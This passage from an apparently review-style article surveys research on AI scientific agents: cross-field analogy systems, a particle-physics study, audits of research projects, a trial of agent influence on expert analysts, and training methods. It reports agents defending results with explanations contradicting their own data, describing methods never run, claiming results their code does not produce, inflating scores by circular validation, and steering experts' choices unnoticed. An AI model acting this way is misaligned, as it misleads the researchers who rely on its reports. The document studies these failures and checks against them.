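The models may also look better in this comparison than they should, because the people were not experts in the sources. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people said what a floating balloon is like. Novices usually named other things in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists named other cases in which something light rises through something denser, such as warm water in a cold sea. A comparison with scientists working in their own field might give very different results.

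### Searching other fields for a method

Researchers have started to build systems that deliberately look for methods to borrow from other fields, which is worthwhile because different fields often solve the same problem under different names. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, gives the example of estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Control engineers call the method a Kalman filter, drug researchers call it Bayesian forecasting, and geoscientists call it data assimilation, so an ordinary literature search would rarely connect them.

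Kulikowski's system uses Claude Haiku, a small model, to describe what each paper computes without naming the field or any standard method. For example, it describes PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, as a random walk on a network. The system then looks for papers from different fields with similar descriptions. Kulikowski tested it on 109 papers from 18 families of methods, using a score that is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one. Searching the abstracts scored 0.22, and searching the descriptions scored 0.51.

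Kulikowski also ran both kinds of test described at the start of this section on ten papers. A second model rewrote each paper twice, once changing only the field and once changing only the computation. Similarity to the original was scored from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

| Text compared | New field, same computation | Same field, new computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripped description | 0.72 | 0.46 |
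| Abstract | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The stripped descriptions followed the computation. So even a small model can separate structure from vocabulary reasonably well when instructed to, at least when it is describing a paper rather than solving a problem.

In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) use Gentner's theory more directly. Their system first lists the objects in a biomedical problem and the relations between them. It then finds a problem in another field with matching objects and at least some of the same relations, and searches that field for a solution. An automated judge rated 50 to 69% of the solutions as novel, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 9% when the same models proposed solutions directly. Human judges considered 67% of the borrowed solutions a reasonable approach to the problem.

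Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, set a stricter standard for a good match. The two papers must share no topic, but at least two objects and one relation must correspond. The borrowed idea must also help solve the problem. They judge this separately because analogous problems don't always share a solution. They built 1,300 test questions from citations in which one paper had used an idea from another topic. Existing search tools placed the right paper in the top ten of 151 candidates for at most 26% of the questions, compared with 7% by chance. A language model that read and compared the candidates did so for 81%.

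These systems have proposed far more transfers than anyone has carried out. Jung and colleagues carried out none, although their examples come from transfers that human authors had already made. Shen and colleagues implemented one promising solution for each of four problems:

- To predict how cells respond to treatments, they borrowed a method that economists use when consumers react differently to a policy. Adding it to an existing approach cut one measure of error from 1.65 to 0.13 and left the accuracy of average predictions about the same.
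- To detect communication between cells, they borrowed the signal-to-noise ratio from telecommunications. It beat all 14 existing methods on one of two measures.
- To study how the two halves of the brain interact, they started from an analogy with traffic in communication networks. It led them to a causal discovery method that allows for each signal's resemblance to its own recent past. Its results largely agreed with those of the published method, with a rank correlation of 0.73.
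- To predict the properties of short strands of genetic material, they borrowed a way of valuing chess pieces by their position on the board. It improved on a simple linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons.

It is impressive that all four solutions gave usable results, but Shen and colleagues chose them because they looked promising. They acknowledge that not every analogy leads to a feasible solution, and their results don't show how many would fail.

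Kulikowski also carried out four transfers, but only one could be checked against an outside reference. In that one, a standard statistical solver replaced a specialised program for setting drug doses, using data from 20 people. It estimated that the body clears the drug at 3.90 litres per hour, compared with 4.00 from the original program. The other three reproduced known links, using artificial data or special cases. One borrowed a method from recommender systems that works when a few hidden factors explain most of a table. It cut the error by 69%, but on artificial data that had this property.

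The evidence is even weaker for transfers that nobody had planted in the collection. Three language models judged from the abstracts that 8 of the system's 30 best new pairs were genuine, compared with none of 30 random pairs. These judgments are fallible, since the models also rejected 3 of 23 pairs that Kulikowski knew to be genuine.

### A good parallel with one broken condition

One of Shen and colleagues' example analogies links the brain to the Earth. Active brain cells correspond to earthquakes, brain tissue to rock, and electrodes on the head to seismic stations. In both cases, signals from hidden sources pass through uneven material, and sensors outside record a mixture of them. The system proposes borrowing a method that seismologists use to locate earthquakes.

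That method compares the times at which waves from neighbouring earthquakes reach the same station. Seismic waves take seconds or minutes to arrive, so the differences are easy to measure. The electric field of an active brain cell reaches every electrode at practically the same instant. (Activity spreads more slowly between brain regions, but it travels along nerve fibres, not from the source to the sensor.) The analogy holds in nearly every other respect, but the method would have no useful arrival times to compare.

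A model can thus be good at finding structural parallels and bad at telling when a method applies. It can propose a parallel from a few matching relations of its choosing, but to apply the method safely it has to check every condition the method depends on, including those not covered by the analogy. If a method has five conditions and each has an independent 90% chance of holding in a new field, the chance that all five hold is only about 59%.

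The Monty Hall variant shows the same thing on a small scale. Besides wording, it shares structure with the classic puzzle: three doors, a host who knows where the car is, and an offer to switch. A model that maps these relations correctly will still give the wrong answer unless it notices that the host can now reveal the prize. Some failures on look-alikes may therefore come from checking the structure incompletely rather than from attending only to the wording.

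The two tasks also differ in how many bad suggestions are acceptable. A brainstorming session is worthwhile if one suggestion in ten works, but an analyst who applies a single borrowed method to real data needs that method to work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models draw on so many fields that they can find an attractive link between almost any two concepts. It recommends that an AI scientist work out where each analogy breaks down and test its predictions. Checking what the calculation takes as input would expose the problem with the earthquake method before anyone collected data.

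## Research agents that choose and defend their own method

An agent that runs its own simulations can test a method under new conditions before relying on it. It may also have to explain why the method works, and benchmarks such as P-Bench don't score that explanation. People use the explanation to judge where else the method should work, so a wrong one can lead them to apply the method where it fails, even when the original result looks right.

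*Position* (Eulig, 2026) examines such explanations using a problem from particle physics. In each of the study's 28 episodes, one agent worked from a question to a final report. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 20 episodes, and two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran four each.

### Two particles passing a sensor

Some neutrino detectors consist of light sensors embedded in ice. Muons and electrons both give off light as they pass through the ice, and physicists want to know which particle caused a flash. Each agent received a simulation of a single sensor and had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. The particles passed 10 to 25 metres from the sensor, and each simulation produced 50 events.

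A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. Only one short stretch of its path sends light directly to the sensor, and that light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Scattered light and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

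A sound way to separate muons from electrons is to measure the share of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Physics predicts a higher share for muons because their direct light arrives in a sharp burst.

Three of the five agents that worked without hints came close to this idea. They also measured an early share, but defined "early" as the first 20 to 25% of the time between each event's first and last photons. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated the particles well, but in the opposite direction. At 25 metres, it was 0.51 for both.

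The scaled window gives these results because its length depends on the last photon. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14, so the electron event is more likely to include a very late one. Suppose nearly all of its photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds, but one scattered photon arrives at 100. The window, which is the first quarter of the event, then lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the photons. If a muon event's last photon arrives at 24 nanoseconds, its window lasts only 6, and many of its later photons fall outside. At 25 metres, both particles produce about four photons per event, so the difference disappears.

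The agents explained the result at 10 metres differently. They wrote, for example, that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the leading edge. None of the three calculated the share of the light in the first nanosecond, which in the same data was about twice as high for muons as for electrons.

Photon counts may affect the valid signal too. The first of 114 photons tends to arrive further ahead of the rest than the first of 14 does, which would lower the share of the electrons' photons that arrive in the first nanosecond. At 25 metres, where the photon counts are equal, this signal is also nearly the same for both particles, at 0.43 for muons and 0.42 for electrons over about 500 events of each. Eulig attributes the similarity to the small number of photons. Comparing events with equal photon counts at closer range would show how much of the separation comes from the muon's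 geometry alone.

### Four prompts

Eulig varied how much help the agents received. The table shows how many Claude episodes settled on the narrow early window, and how many episodes of each kind used wrong physics to defend a result that looked right.

| Prompt | What it added to the question | Claude: chose the narrow window | Claude: wrong physics | Gemini: wrong physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
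| Open-ended | Nothing | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | A required procedure, including a list of what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Signal supplied | The formula and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | One false and one partly true claim about possible signals | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Four of the 20 Claude episodes and three of the eight Gemini episodes used wrong physics to defend a result that looked right. Another Gemini episode claimed nearly complete separation at 10 metres when its data showed almost none. Eulig left it out of the count because its result was also wrong.

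Even with only five episodes per prompt, the difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Claude could carry out the sound analysis once it had the formula. Similarly, supplying the correct formula closed most of the gap on the atmospheric problems. All five agents that received the formula also warned that the signal becomes unreliable at 25 metres.

The five-step procedure helped less than the table suggests. The fall from three faulty explanations to none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Three of the five agents stopped using arrival times and counted photons instead, and a fourth used a statistical classifier. None of the four gave a physical explanation for its final choice, so none could be counted as having a faulty one.

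The procedure called for several time windows, and all five agents tried several. But four tried only windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, although the signal is clearest between 0.5 and 2. They found weak separation and dropped the idea. One of them had correctly described the late light from knocked-loose electrons, which should have pointed it towards a narrow window.

The misleading prompt included the false claim that electrons have the higher early share. All five Claude agents rejected it after looking at the data. One then chose a different signal, the spread (standard deviation) of the arrival times, and said, without checking the data, that the geometry of the muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

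### What counted as wrong physics

Eulig worked alone and classified every episode after the episodes had finished, by reading the final reports. An episode counted as faulty if its result held up when recalculated but its explanation contradicted its own data, or it presented a finding from one or two distances as general.

Some of these decisions depend on how literally one reads the agent. In one of the three open-ended episodes counted as faulty, the agent wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons". This is true of the scaled window the agent had defined, but false as a claim about which particle's light arrives in a sharper burst. Eulig read it as a claim about the light because a method for identifying particles needs a physical basis. In all three episodes, the agents also used the scaled window as a secondary measure alongside another signal, and limited their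 claims to the distances where the window worked.

Eulig concludes that agents are reliable tools but unreliable co-authors. The evidence shows that these errors happen but not how often, because it comes from one simulated detector, a few episodes and models that are no longer the newest. The Gemini episodes also used different software to connect the model to its tools, so any difference between Claude and Gemini could come from that software.

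### Testing an explanation somewhere else

Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check*, which tests an agent's explanation under a condition the agent did not use to support it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given the five-step prompt, claimed that electron light is more spread out than muon light at every distance.

1. Extract the mechanism from the report. Here, the electron's shower spreads out the arrival times of its light.
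2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, for a condition not used to support the claim. At 20 metres, the spread should be larger for electrons than for muons.
3. Get data for that condition, from the agent's own results or from one more simulation. The agent's results at 20 metres gave a spread of 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons.
4. Score the prediction. It failed, so a person should review the explanation before anyone accepts the claim.

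The prediction holds at 10 metres, with 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons, so a check at that distance alone would have missed the problem.

The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven faulty episodes. Only a companion check caught the other three, which used the scaled window. It calculates the sound signal on the same data and compares the two signals. This requires knowing the sound signal beforehand, so the companion check suits replications and benchmarks but not real discovery.

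Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching seven out of seven shows only that the checks fit these cases. A wrong explanation can also pass if it correctly predicts the result under the chosen condition.

The checks can also raise false alarms, especially with little data. At 25 metres, even the valid signal pointed the wrong way in 11 of 26 simulations of 50 events each, so a regime-shift check that used one such simulation would have rejected the right method 42% of the time. One of the four flags in the study has this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that muon light is more spread out, and its own simulation at 25 metres reversed the order. The original order returned when Eulig combined data from many simulations. The check needs enough data at the new condition to distinguish a failed prediction from noise.

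### Auditing whole research projects

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for failures in complete research projects. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks. Each task described what was known and what remained puzzling, but withheld the paper's method and results. Eight combinations of a language model and agent software each attempted every task, from forming an idea to reviewing their own report. This produced 800 projects, averaging 92 steps each.

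In 70 of the tasks, the agent had no score to measure its progress toward an answer. The other 30 had a measurable target, but Fei and colleagues argue that a score alone is easy to manipulate. For example, an agent can raise its score through circular validation, which means testing a result against something derived from that result, so the test can't fail.

They therefore examined the code, logs and data as well as the reports. An agent may describe a method it never ran or claim a result its code doesn't produce, and neither problem is visible in the report. These are more serious versions of the false label in the atmospheric study, where models used one set of coefficients and named another.

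Experts used these records to define 45 kinds of failure, and a judging agent then looked for them in all 800 projects. On 50 projects that experts had also labelled, the agent found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 64% for a single call to a model that saw only the transcript. About 15% of the agent's findings did not match the experts' labels, so its reports are useful for locating problems but need checking.

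Fei and colleagues conclude that agents don't habitually compare what they wrote with what they found and revise it when the two disagree. They attribute this to the models, because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and agent software. But each model ran in only one kind of software. Six, including Claude Opus 4.8, ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each ran in their own company's software. The experiment therefore can't separate the models' effect from the software's, and Fei and colleagues leave open whether better software could solve the problem.

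### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

In a larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined how agents respond to evidence. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required agents to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the substances in a solution.

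A model labelled each step in the records of the agents' work as a hypothesis, a piece of evidence, a test, an update and so on. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and then did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise one in response to contrary evidence.

Leaving evidence unused is not always bad science, since an agent whose evidence supports its hypothesis has nothing to revise. The rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a fixed procedure, where a routine result often needs no response. The 60% rate in hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying, because the evidence in those tasks should determine the next step.

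The labels are also open to doubt because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, assigned them. The other two were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the open model gpt-oss-120b, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by starting them with steps from an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps improved results in some of the procedural tasks, but in the harder tasks agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. The choice between two ways of organising the agent's work made little difference to success. It accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Both ways were fairly simple, though, and neither added an outside check on the result.

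### A judge for simulation code

An outside check can be very effective when a program can test a method's assumptions. Many simulations divide space into cells and advance in small time steps, and common schemes become unstable if a wave can cross more than one cell in a step. For sound travelling at 340 metres per second through one-metre cells, the step can't exceed about 2.9 milliseconds. A program can check the step size against this limit before the simulation starts.

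*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. One agent turns a request into a formal specification of the equations, boundaries and required accuracy. A second agent, the Judge, runs five checks, including whether the units agree and whether the planned method is stable. A third writes and runs the code. The Judge then examines the result for signs of error, such as mass that appears from nowhere, and can send the problem back for up to three redesigns.

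Yang reports that silent failures across 134 test cases fell from 56 (42%) without the Judge to 8 (6%) with the checks before execution, and to 2 (1.5%) after adding the checks on the result. Both remaining failures were in systems that can settle into more than one state, as when a compressed column can buckle to either side.

A silent failure here is an answer that looks correct and carries no warning but misses the required accuracy when compared with an expert's. Refusals don't count as silent failures, so a Judge that rejected every problem would score 0%. The 1.5% therefore has to be read alongside the number of problems the system solved.

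The best evidence for that comes from 72 problems that 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research. An independent coordinator collected them all before the system attempted any.

| Outcome with the Judge | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 58 |
| Correct, but flagged for doubtful quality | 6 |
| Rightly rejected as badly posed | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
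| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

The system solved 64 of the 72 problems (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. It refused only five, three of them correctly, so it did not avoid silent failures by refusing most problems.

The headline figures are harder to interpret because they combine these 72 problems with 12 that Yang used to design the Judge and 50 inputs meant to defeat it. Given the failure rates for the first two groups, about 17 of the 50 hostile inputs (34%) must have failed silently without the Judge, compared with 47% of the scientists' ordinary problems. The rate is probably lower because 40 of the 50 targeted one part of the system, so they are not comparable with complete research problems.

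Yang works for the company that develops the system and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the tests on the 12 design problems, but those problems are the least informative because the Judge was built around them.

The Judge's approach also works only when a program can test the assumptions. The Judge can calculate whether a time step is too long, but no calculation would show whether a letter about one election also made people more interested in the next. Even in physics, the specification can be wrong from the start. Yang gave the first agent 20 requests designed to mislead it, and it wrote incorrect equations for four. The Judge caught all four because of inconsistent units or impossible values, but a wrong equation with consistent units and plausible values could be much harder to catch.

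### Whether the analyst notices

Many researchers rely on a person to review the agent's work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert makes the important decisions. Zhang and Coston cite the trial behind that post as a reason to worry when analysts let a model formulate their problem.

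In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each decision the analysts faced. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and weight farms equally or by production. They could use difference-in-differences or compare the farms' yields directly, with statistical adjustments.

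For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analyst's knowledge. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. For the outcome measure, Zhang and Coston report that analysts chose the agent's option 92% of the time.

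The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depends on an estimate that the four earlier decisions determine. The options the agent had favoured in those decisions were enough on their own to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. KIberblick points out that they also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

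The trial shows that a human reviewer may add little independent judgment. It doesn't show that experts miss errors, because both options were defensible. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, while a direct comparison assumes that the adjustments account for every relevant difference between the farms. An analyst who accepts the agent's method also accepts that method's assumption, perhaps without considering the other one.

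Readers would not have learned this from the analysts' explanations. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. They mostly remembered their choices correctly, but over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. If an agent defended the scaled time window with a plausible account of electron showers, a physicist could present the same account as their own.

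Working with an agent also seems to prevent many errors. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The report omits the size of the group without AI and how its members were chosen, so the comparison may not be fair. But if the gap is really that large, analysts who gave up agents to protect their independence could end up doing worse work.

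Several remedies are meant to keep the benefit while making the choices visible. Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. According to the Chinese report, the researchers suggest that the agent present the best case for both options or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own.

Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. A record of the analyst's original choice would at least let a reviewer see the switch and run the analysis both ways.

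## Training models to recognise when a method stops applying

Standing instructions and outside checks leave the model itself unchanged. So does ECR-Agent's memory of past diagnoses, which a model simply reads along with each new case. Training changes the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Three kinds of training matter here:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* uses worked examples. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce them.
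- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* needs only problems with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
- *Distillation* uses a second model as a teacher. As the student writes, the training moves its probabilities for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) towards the teacher's.

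Most reinforcement learning of this kind rewards only a correct final answer, because that is easy to check. A model that gets the answers right may still be unable to identify when a method applies.

### A statistics agent trained on simulated studies

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 for tasks like those in P-Bench, where an agent has to choose the statistical test itself. Real studies with verified answers are scarce, so they generated 8,642 artificial tasks covering 27 statistical methods. For each method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a program that simulates suitable data and runs the method on it to produce a p-value, which serves as the correct answer. The tasks vary in sample size, strength of effect and scenario, and some prompts include a hint, for example that the data are heavily skewed.

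The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through 4,611 of the tasks, following the same sequence for each: a quick look at the data, a detailed look, a check of the assumptions, the analysis and the conclusion. The assumptions checked depended on the method, such as parallel trends for difference-in-differences. Miao and colleagues kept the 3,851 examples that passed their quality checks, which required the right decision, among other things.

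The second stage was reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. Each attempt earned

0.9 × e^(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × d,

where z is the z-score that corresponds to the reported p-value, z* is the one for the answer key, and d is 1 if the decision about significance is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt without any code or a readable answer earned nothing.

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.04 when the correct value is 0.20. The corresponding z-scores are 2.05 and 1.28, which differ by 0.77, and e^(−0.77) is 0.46. The first part of the reward is 0.9 × 0.46, or about 0.42. The second part is zero because the agent called the effect significant. An agent that treated the doctor's 100 blood pressure readings as independent would report a z-score of 2.5 instead of 1.07 and earn about 0.21.

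Unlike P-Bench's Strict score, the formula caps z-scores at 5, so differences between extremely small p-values cost nothing.

The reward does not depend on whether the agent checked an assumption. A bad method usually lowers the reward because it produces the wrong p-value, but a violation that barely changes the p-value lowers it by almost nothing. A defensible method can also lose much of the reward. One training task compares the response times of two pools of web servers, and its answer key uses the Mann–Whitney test, with a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test gives 0.071 and would earn a reward of about 0.52, although a statistician could defend using it with 200 observations.

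### What the training improved

The 7B model's (about 7 billion parameters) score on P-Bench's hard tasks rose from 13.2% to 30.6% by the Strict standard, and the 14B model's rose from 23.7% to 33.0%. The table shows how much each stage contributed to the percentage of tasks the 7B model solved by that standard.

| Training | Easy, single attempt | Hard, single attempt | Hard, at least once in three attempts |
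| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3 | 13.2 | 25.2 |
| Worked examples only | 30.2 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.4 | 25.2 | 30.3 |
| Both | 65.7 | 30.6 | 44.1 |

The worked examples barely changed the single-attempt success rate, and may have lowered it on the easy tasks. But they seem to have given the model a wider range of analyses to try, since it solved more tasks at least once. Reinforcement learning could then make those occasional successes more regular. Without the examples, reinforcement learning made the model more consistent on a narrower set of tasks. On the easy tasks, the single-attempt success rate rose by 8 points, while the share solved at least once in three attempts fell from 54.7% to 48.2%.

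Much of the gain came from Fisher-R1 finishing the analysis far more often than the untrained model did. Among the attempts that produced a usable analysis, the share with the wrong method also fell, from 21% to 7%. On tasks that called for Spearman's correlation, the test that GPT-5.4 failed to use on the tumours, successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55.

Fisher-R1 still does poorly on tasks with added data problems such as outliers. It solved 23% of these tasks, up from 12%, compared with 57% of other tasks. Limited practice may be part of the reason, because only 60 of the 8,642 training tasks contained such problems. Adding more of them to the training set would be an easy way to test this.

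P-Bench uses data from real studies, so the skills that Fisher-R1 learned on simulated data carry over. But without matched pairs, it isn't clear whether the agent became better at noticing that a usual test fails or just better at statistics. The atmospheric experiments can distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

### Why some formulas stay out of reach

Ran and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking off. They divided 70 of their mechanisms into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. In the simplest version, a program earned 1 if it gave the right answer and 0 otherwise.

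Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy on the 46 textbook traps from 35% to 55%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about 30 times the size of Qwen3.5-9B, scored 57% with thinking off. Much of the gain came from greater general skill at such calculations. On a separate set of problems, Qwen3-8B gained 20 points on traps that break the usual method, 21 on traps that only change a geometric detail, and 40 on the unaltered originals.

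Results differed sharply between mechanisms, which the averages don't show. Before training, Ran and colleagues sampled 1,280 answers per mechanism, 64 for each of 20 outside problems. Qwen3-8B solved none of the problems for 14 mechanisms, and Qwen3.5-9B solved none for 5. After reinforcement learning, the model solved at least half of the outside problems in only 3 of these 19 cases.

The reason is that the training scores each program relative to the others written for the same problem. The model writes eight programs per problem, and the training subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of the eight is right, the average is 0.125. The right program then scores 2.47 and each wrong one −0.35, so the training makes the right one more likely. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every score is zero and the model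 learns nothing from that problem.

If each program has a probability p of being right, the chance of a group with both right and wrong programs is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

The second term is the chance that all eight are wrong, and the third is the chance that all eight are right. The result is about 4% at p = 0.005 and 57% at p = 0.1. The table compares this result with what Qwen3-8B learned, leaving out mechanisms it could already solve at least half the time.

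| Success rate before training | Chance of a useful group | Mechanisms learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5% | Below 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5 to 2% | 4 to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2 to 10% | 15 to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| Above 10% | Above 57% | 10 of 10 |

A 4% chance per group can still be enough for the model to learn, because it returns to each mechanism many times. Over 50 groups, the chance of at least one useful group is 87%. If the success rate is zero, more practice doesn't help. Ran and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500 answers to the outside problems earned a reward.

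Qwen3.5-9B fits the pattern less neatly. It shows no steady rise across the middle of the range, but only seven of its mechanisms fell there. A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model lacks the formula, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would still produce no correct answer in 1,280 attempts about 28% of the time.

### Adding the missing formula

A single worked example was often enough to start the learning. Ran and colleagues took 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and that reinforcement learning had not fixed. They randomly gave each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 examples, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. They did this twice, with different random assignments. Each example was a program the model had written itself when the prompt contained the right formula. The researchers checked that the program solved both the inside and the outside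 version, then paired it with the original problem text, without the formula.

The model learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of 8 without them. Final accuracy on the outside problems was 61 points higher with examples (interval 38.5 to 82.9). Because the mechanisms that got examples were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to those mechanisms being easier.

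After fine-tuning on one example, accuracy was just 3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. With four examples, accuracy was 51% after fine-tuning and 88% after reinforcement learning. The formula for useful groups predicts gains like these, because the model needs only an occasional success for the rewards to build on.

The replication was less conclusive. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B did 50 points better with examples, but the interval was −20 to 94. Ran and colleagues had required a difference of at least 30 points with an interval entirely above zero, so the replication missed its criterion. Only three of its twelve mechanisms served as controls without examples, and the model learned one of those anyway. It learned the mechanism in all seven cases with four examples, so the result looks more like the product of a small experiment than a contradiction of the earlier finding.

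The content of the training examples seems to matter. When Ran and colleagues trained the model on the same formula as a one-sentence statement, accuracy rose by only 6.5 points, with an interval of −9 to 20. The model couldn't repeat the sentence afterwards, so it may never have learned the formula. A sentence in the prompt had worked well because the model could read it while solving the problem. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix misapplied methods by training a model on textbooks, though it comes from only four short question-and-answer items per formula.

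Distillation is another option, and the teacher need not be a larger model. Ran and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B with the correct formula in its prompt. The student was given only the problem and wrote its own program, and the training compared the two models' probabilities at every token. Suppose the student has written "forcing = 5.35 *" in a program about carbon dioxide. The teacher might give "log" a 90% probability of being the next token, while the student gives it 1%. The training raises the student's probability for "log" even if all eight of its programs are wrong.

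Distillation raised accuracy from 0 to 71% on seven mechanisms that the model had never solved without the formula but could solve with it. Accuracy stayed at 0 when the teacher had no formula or had the formula for a different mechanism. The test covered only seven mechanisms, and each control ran only once. Still, the gain clearly came from the formula and not just from the extra guidance.

Ran and colleagues considered using two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as teachers, but first tested them on the 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved. Without the formula, one could reliably solve none of the mechanisms and the other only one, so the researchers dropped the plan.

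The results suggest a way to choose between the methods. A developer can sample the model's answers and use reinforcement learning for the mechanisms it sometimes solves. For the rest, the developer can test whether the model succeeds with the formula in its prompt. If it does, distillation or worked examples may help. The model's accuracy with the formula predicted fairly well which mechanisms distillation would fix, but was no better than chance at predicting which ones reinforcement learning would fix.

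### Better answers and worse judgement

For the most important result, Ran and colleagues asked the models to report, with each answer, whether the standard treatment was valid. The score is the share of outside problems where a model reports that the treatment fails, minus the share of inside problems where it reports the same, so a model can't raise its score by reporting failure every time.

Rewarding correct answers lowered this score. On the mechanisms the models had learned to solve, it fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models had become much better at the calculations but worse at identifying which ones the standard formula applied to.

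Ran and colleagues also tried a reward based mostly on the answer and otherwise on whether the model judged the formula correctly. The model learned to make this judgement, and the improvement carried over to mechanisms outside the training set. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Change in score after rewarding answers, on learned mechanisms | Advantage of also rewarding the verdict, on new mechanisms |
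| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.5 (−19.5 to −0.3) | +25.3 (15.8 to 35.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −15.2 (−27.3 to −4.2) | +54.9 (44.3 to 65.4) |

Training for correct answers evidently doesn't reliably teach a model to recognise when its methods apply, at least for models of this size, so developers who want that ability probably have to reward it directly. Encouragingly, the skill seems fairly general. Practice at judging some formulas helped the models judge others, though they have to learn replacement formulas one mechanism at a time.

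These results call for caution for several reasons. The interval around the fall for Qwen3-8B only just excludes zero. The comparison in the last column also favours the models trained to give verdicts, because the other models never saw that instruction in training. Before the experiment, Ran and colleagues had decided to count the transfer as confirmed only if the two rewards produced accuracy within three points of each other. Accuracy differed by more than that in both models, so they reported the figures without claiming that the transfer was confirmed. A later analysis with a second run of Qwen3.5-9B met the condition for that model.

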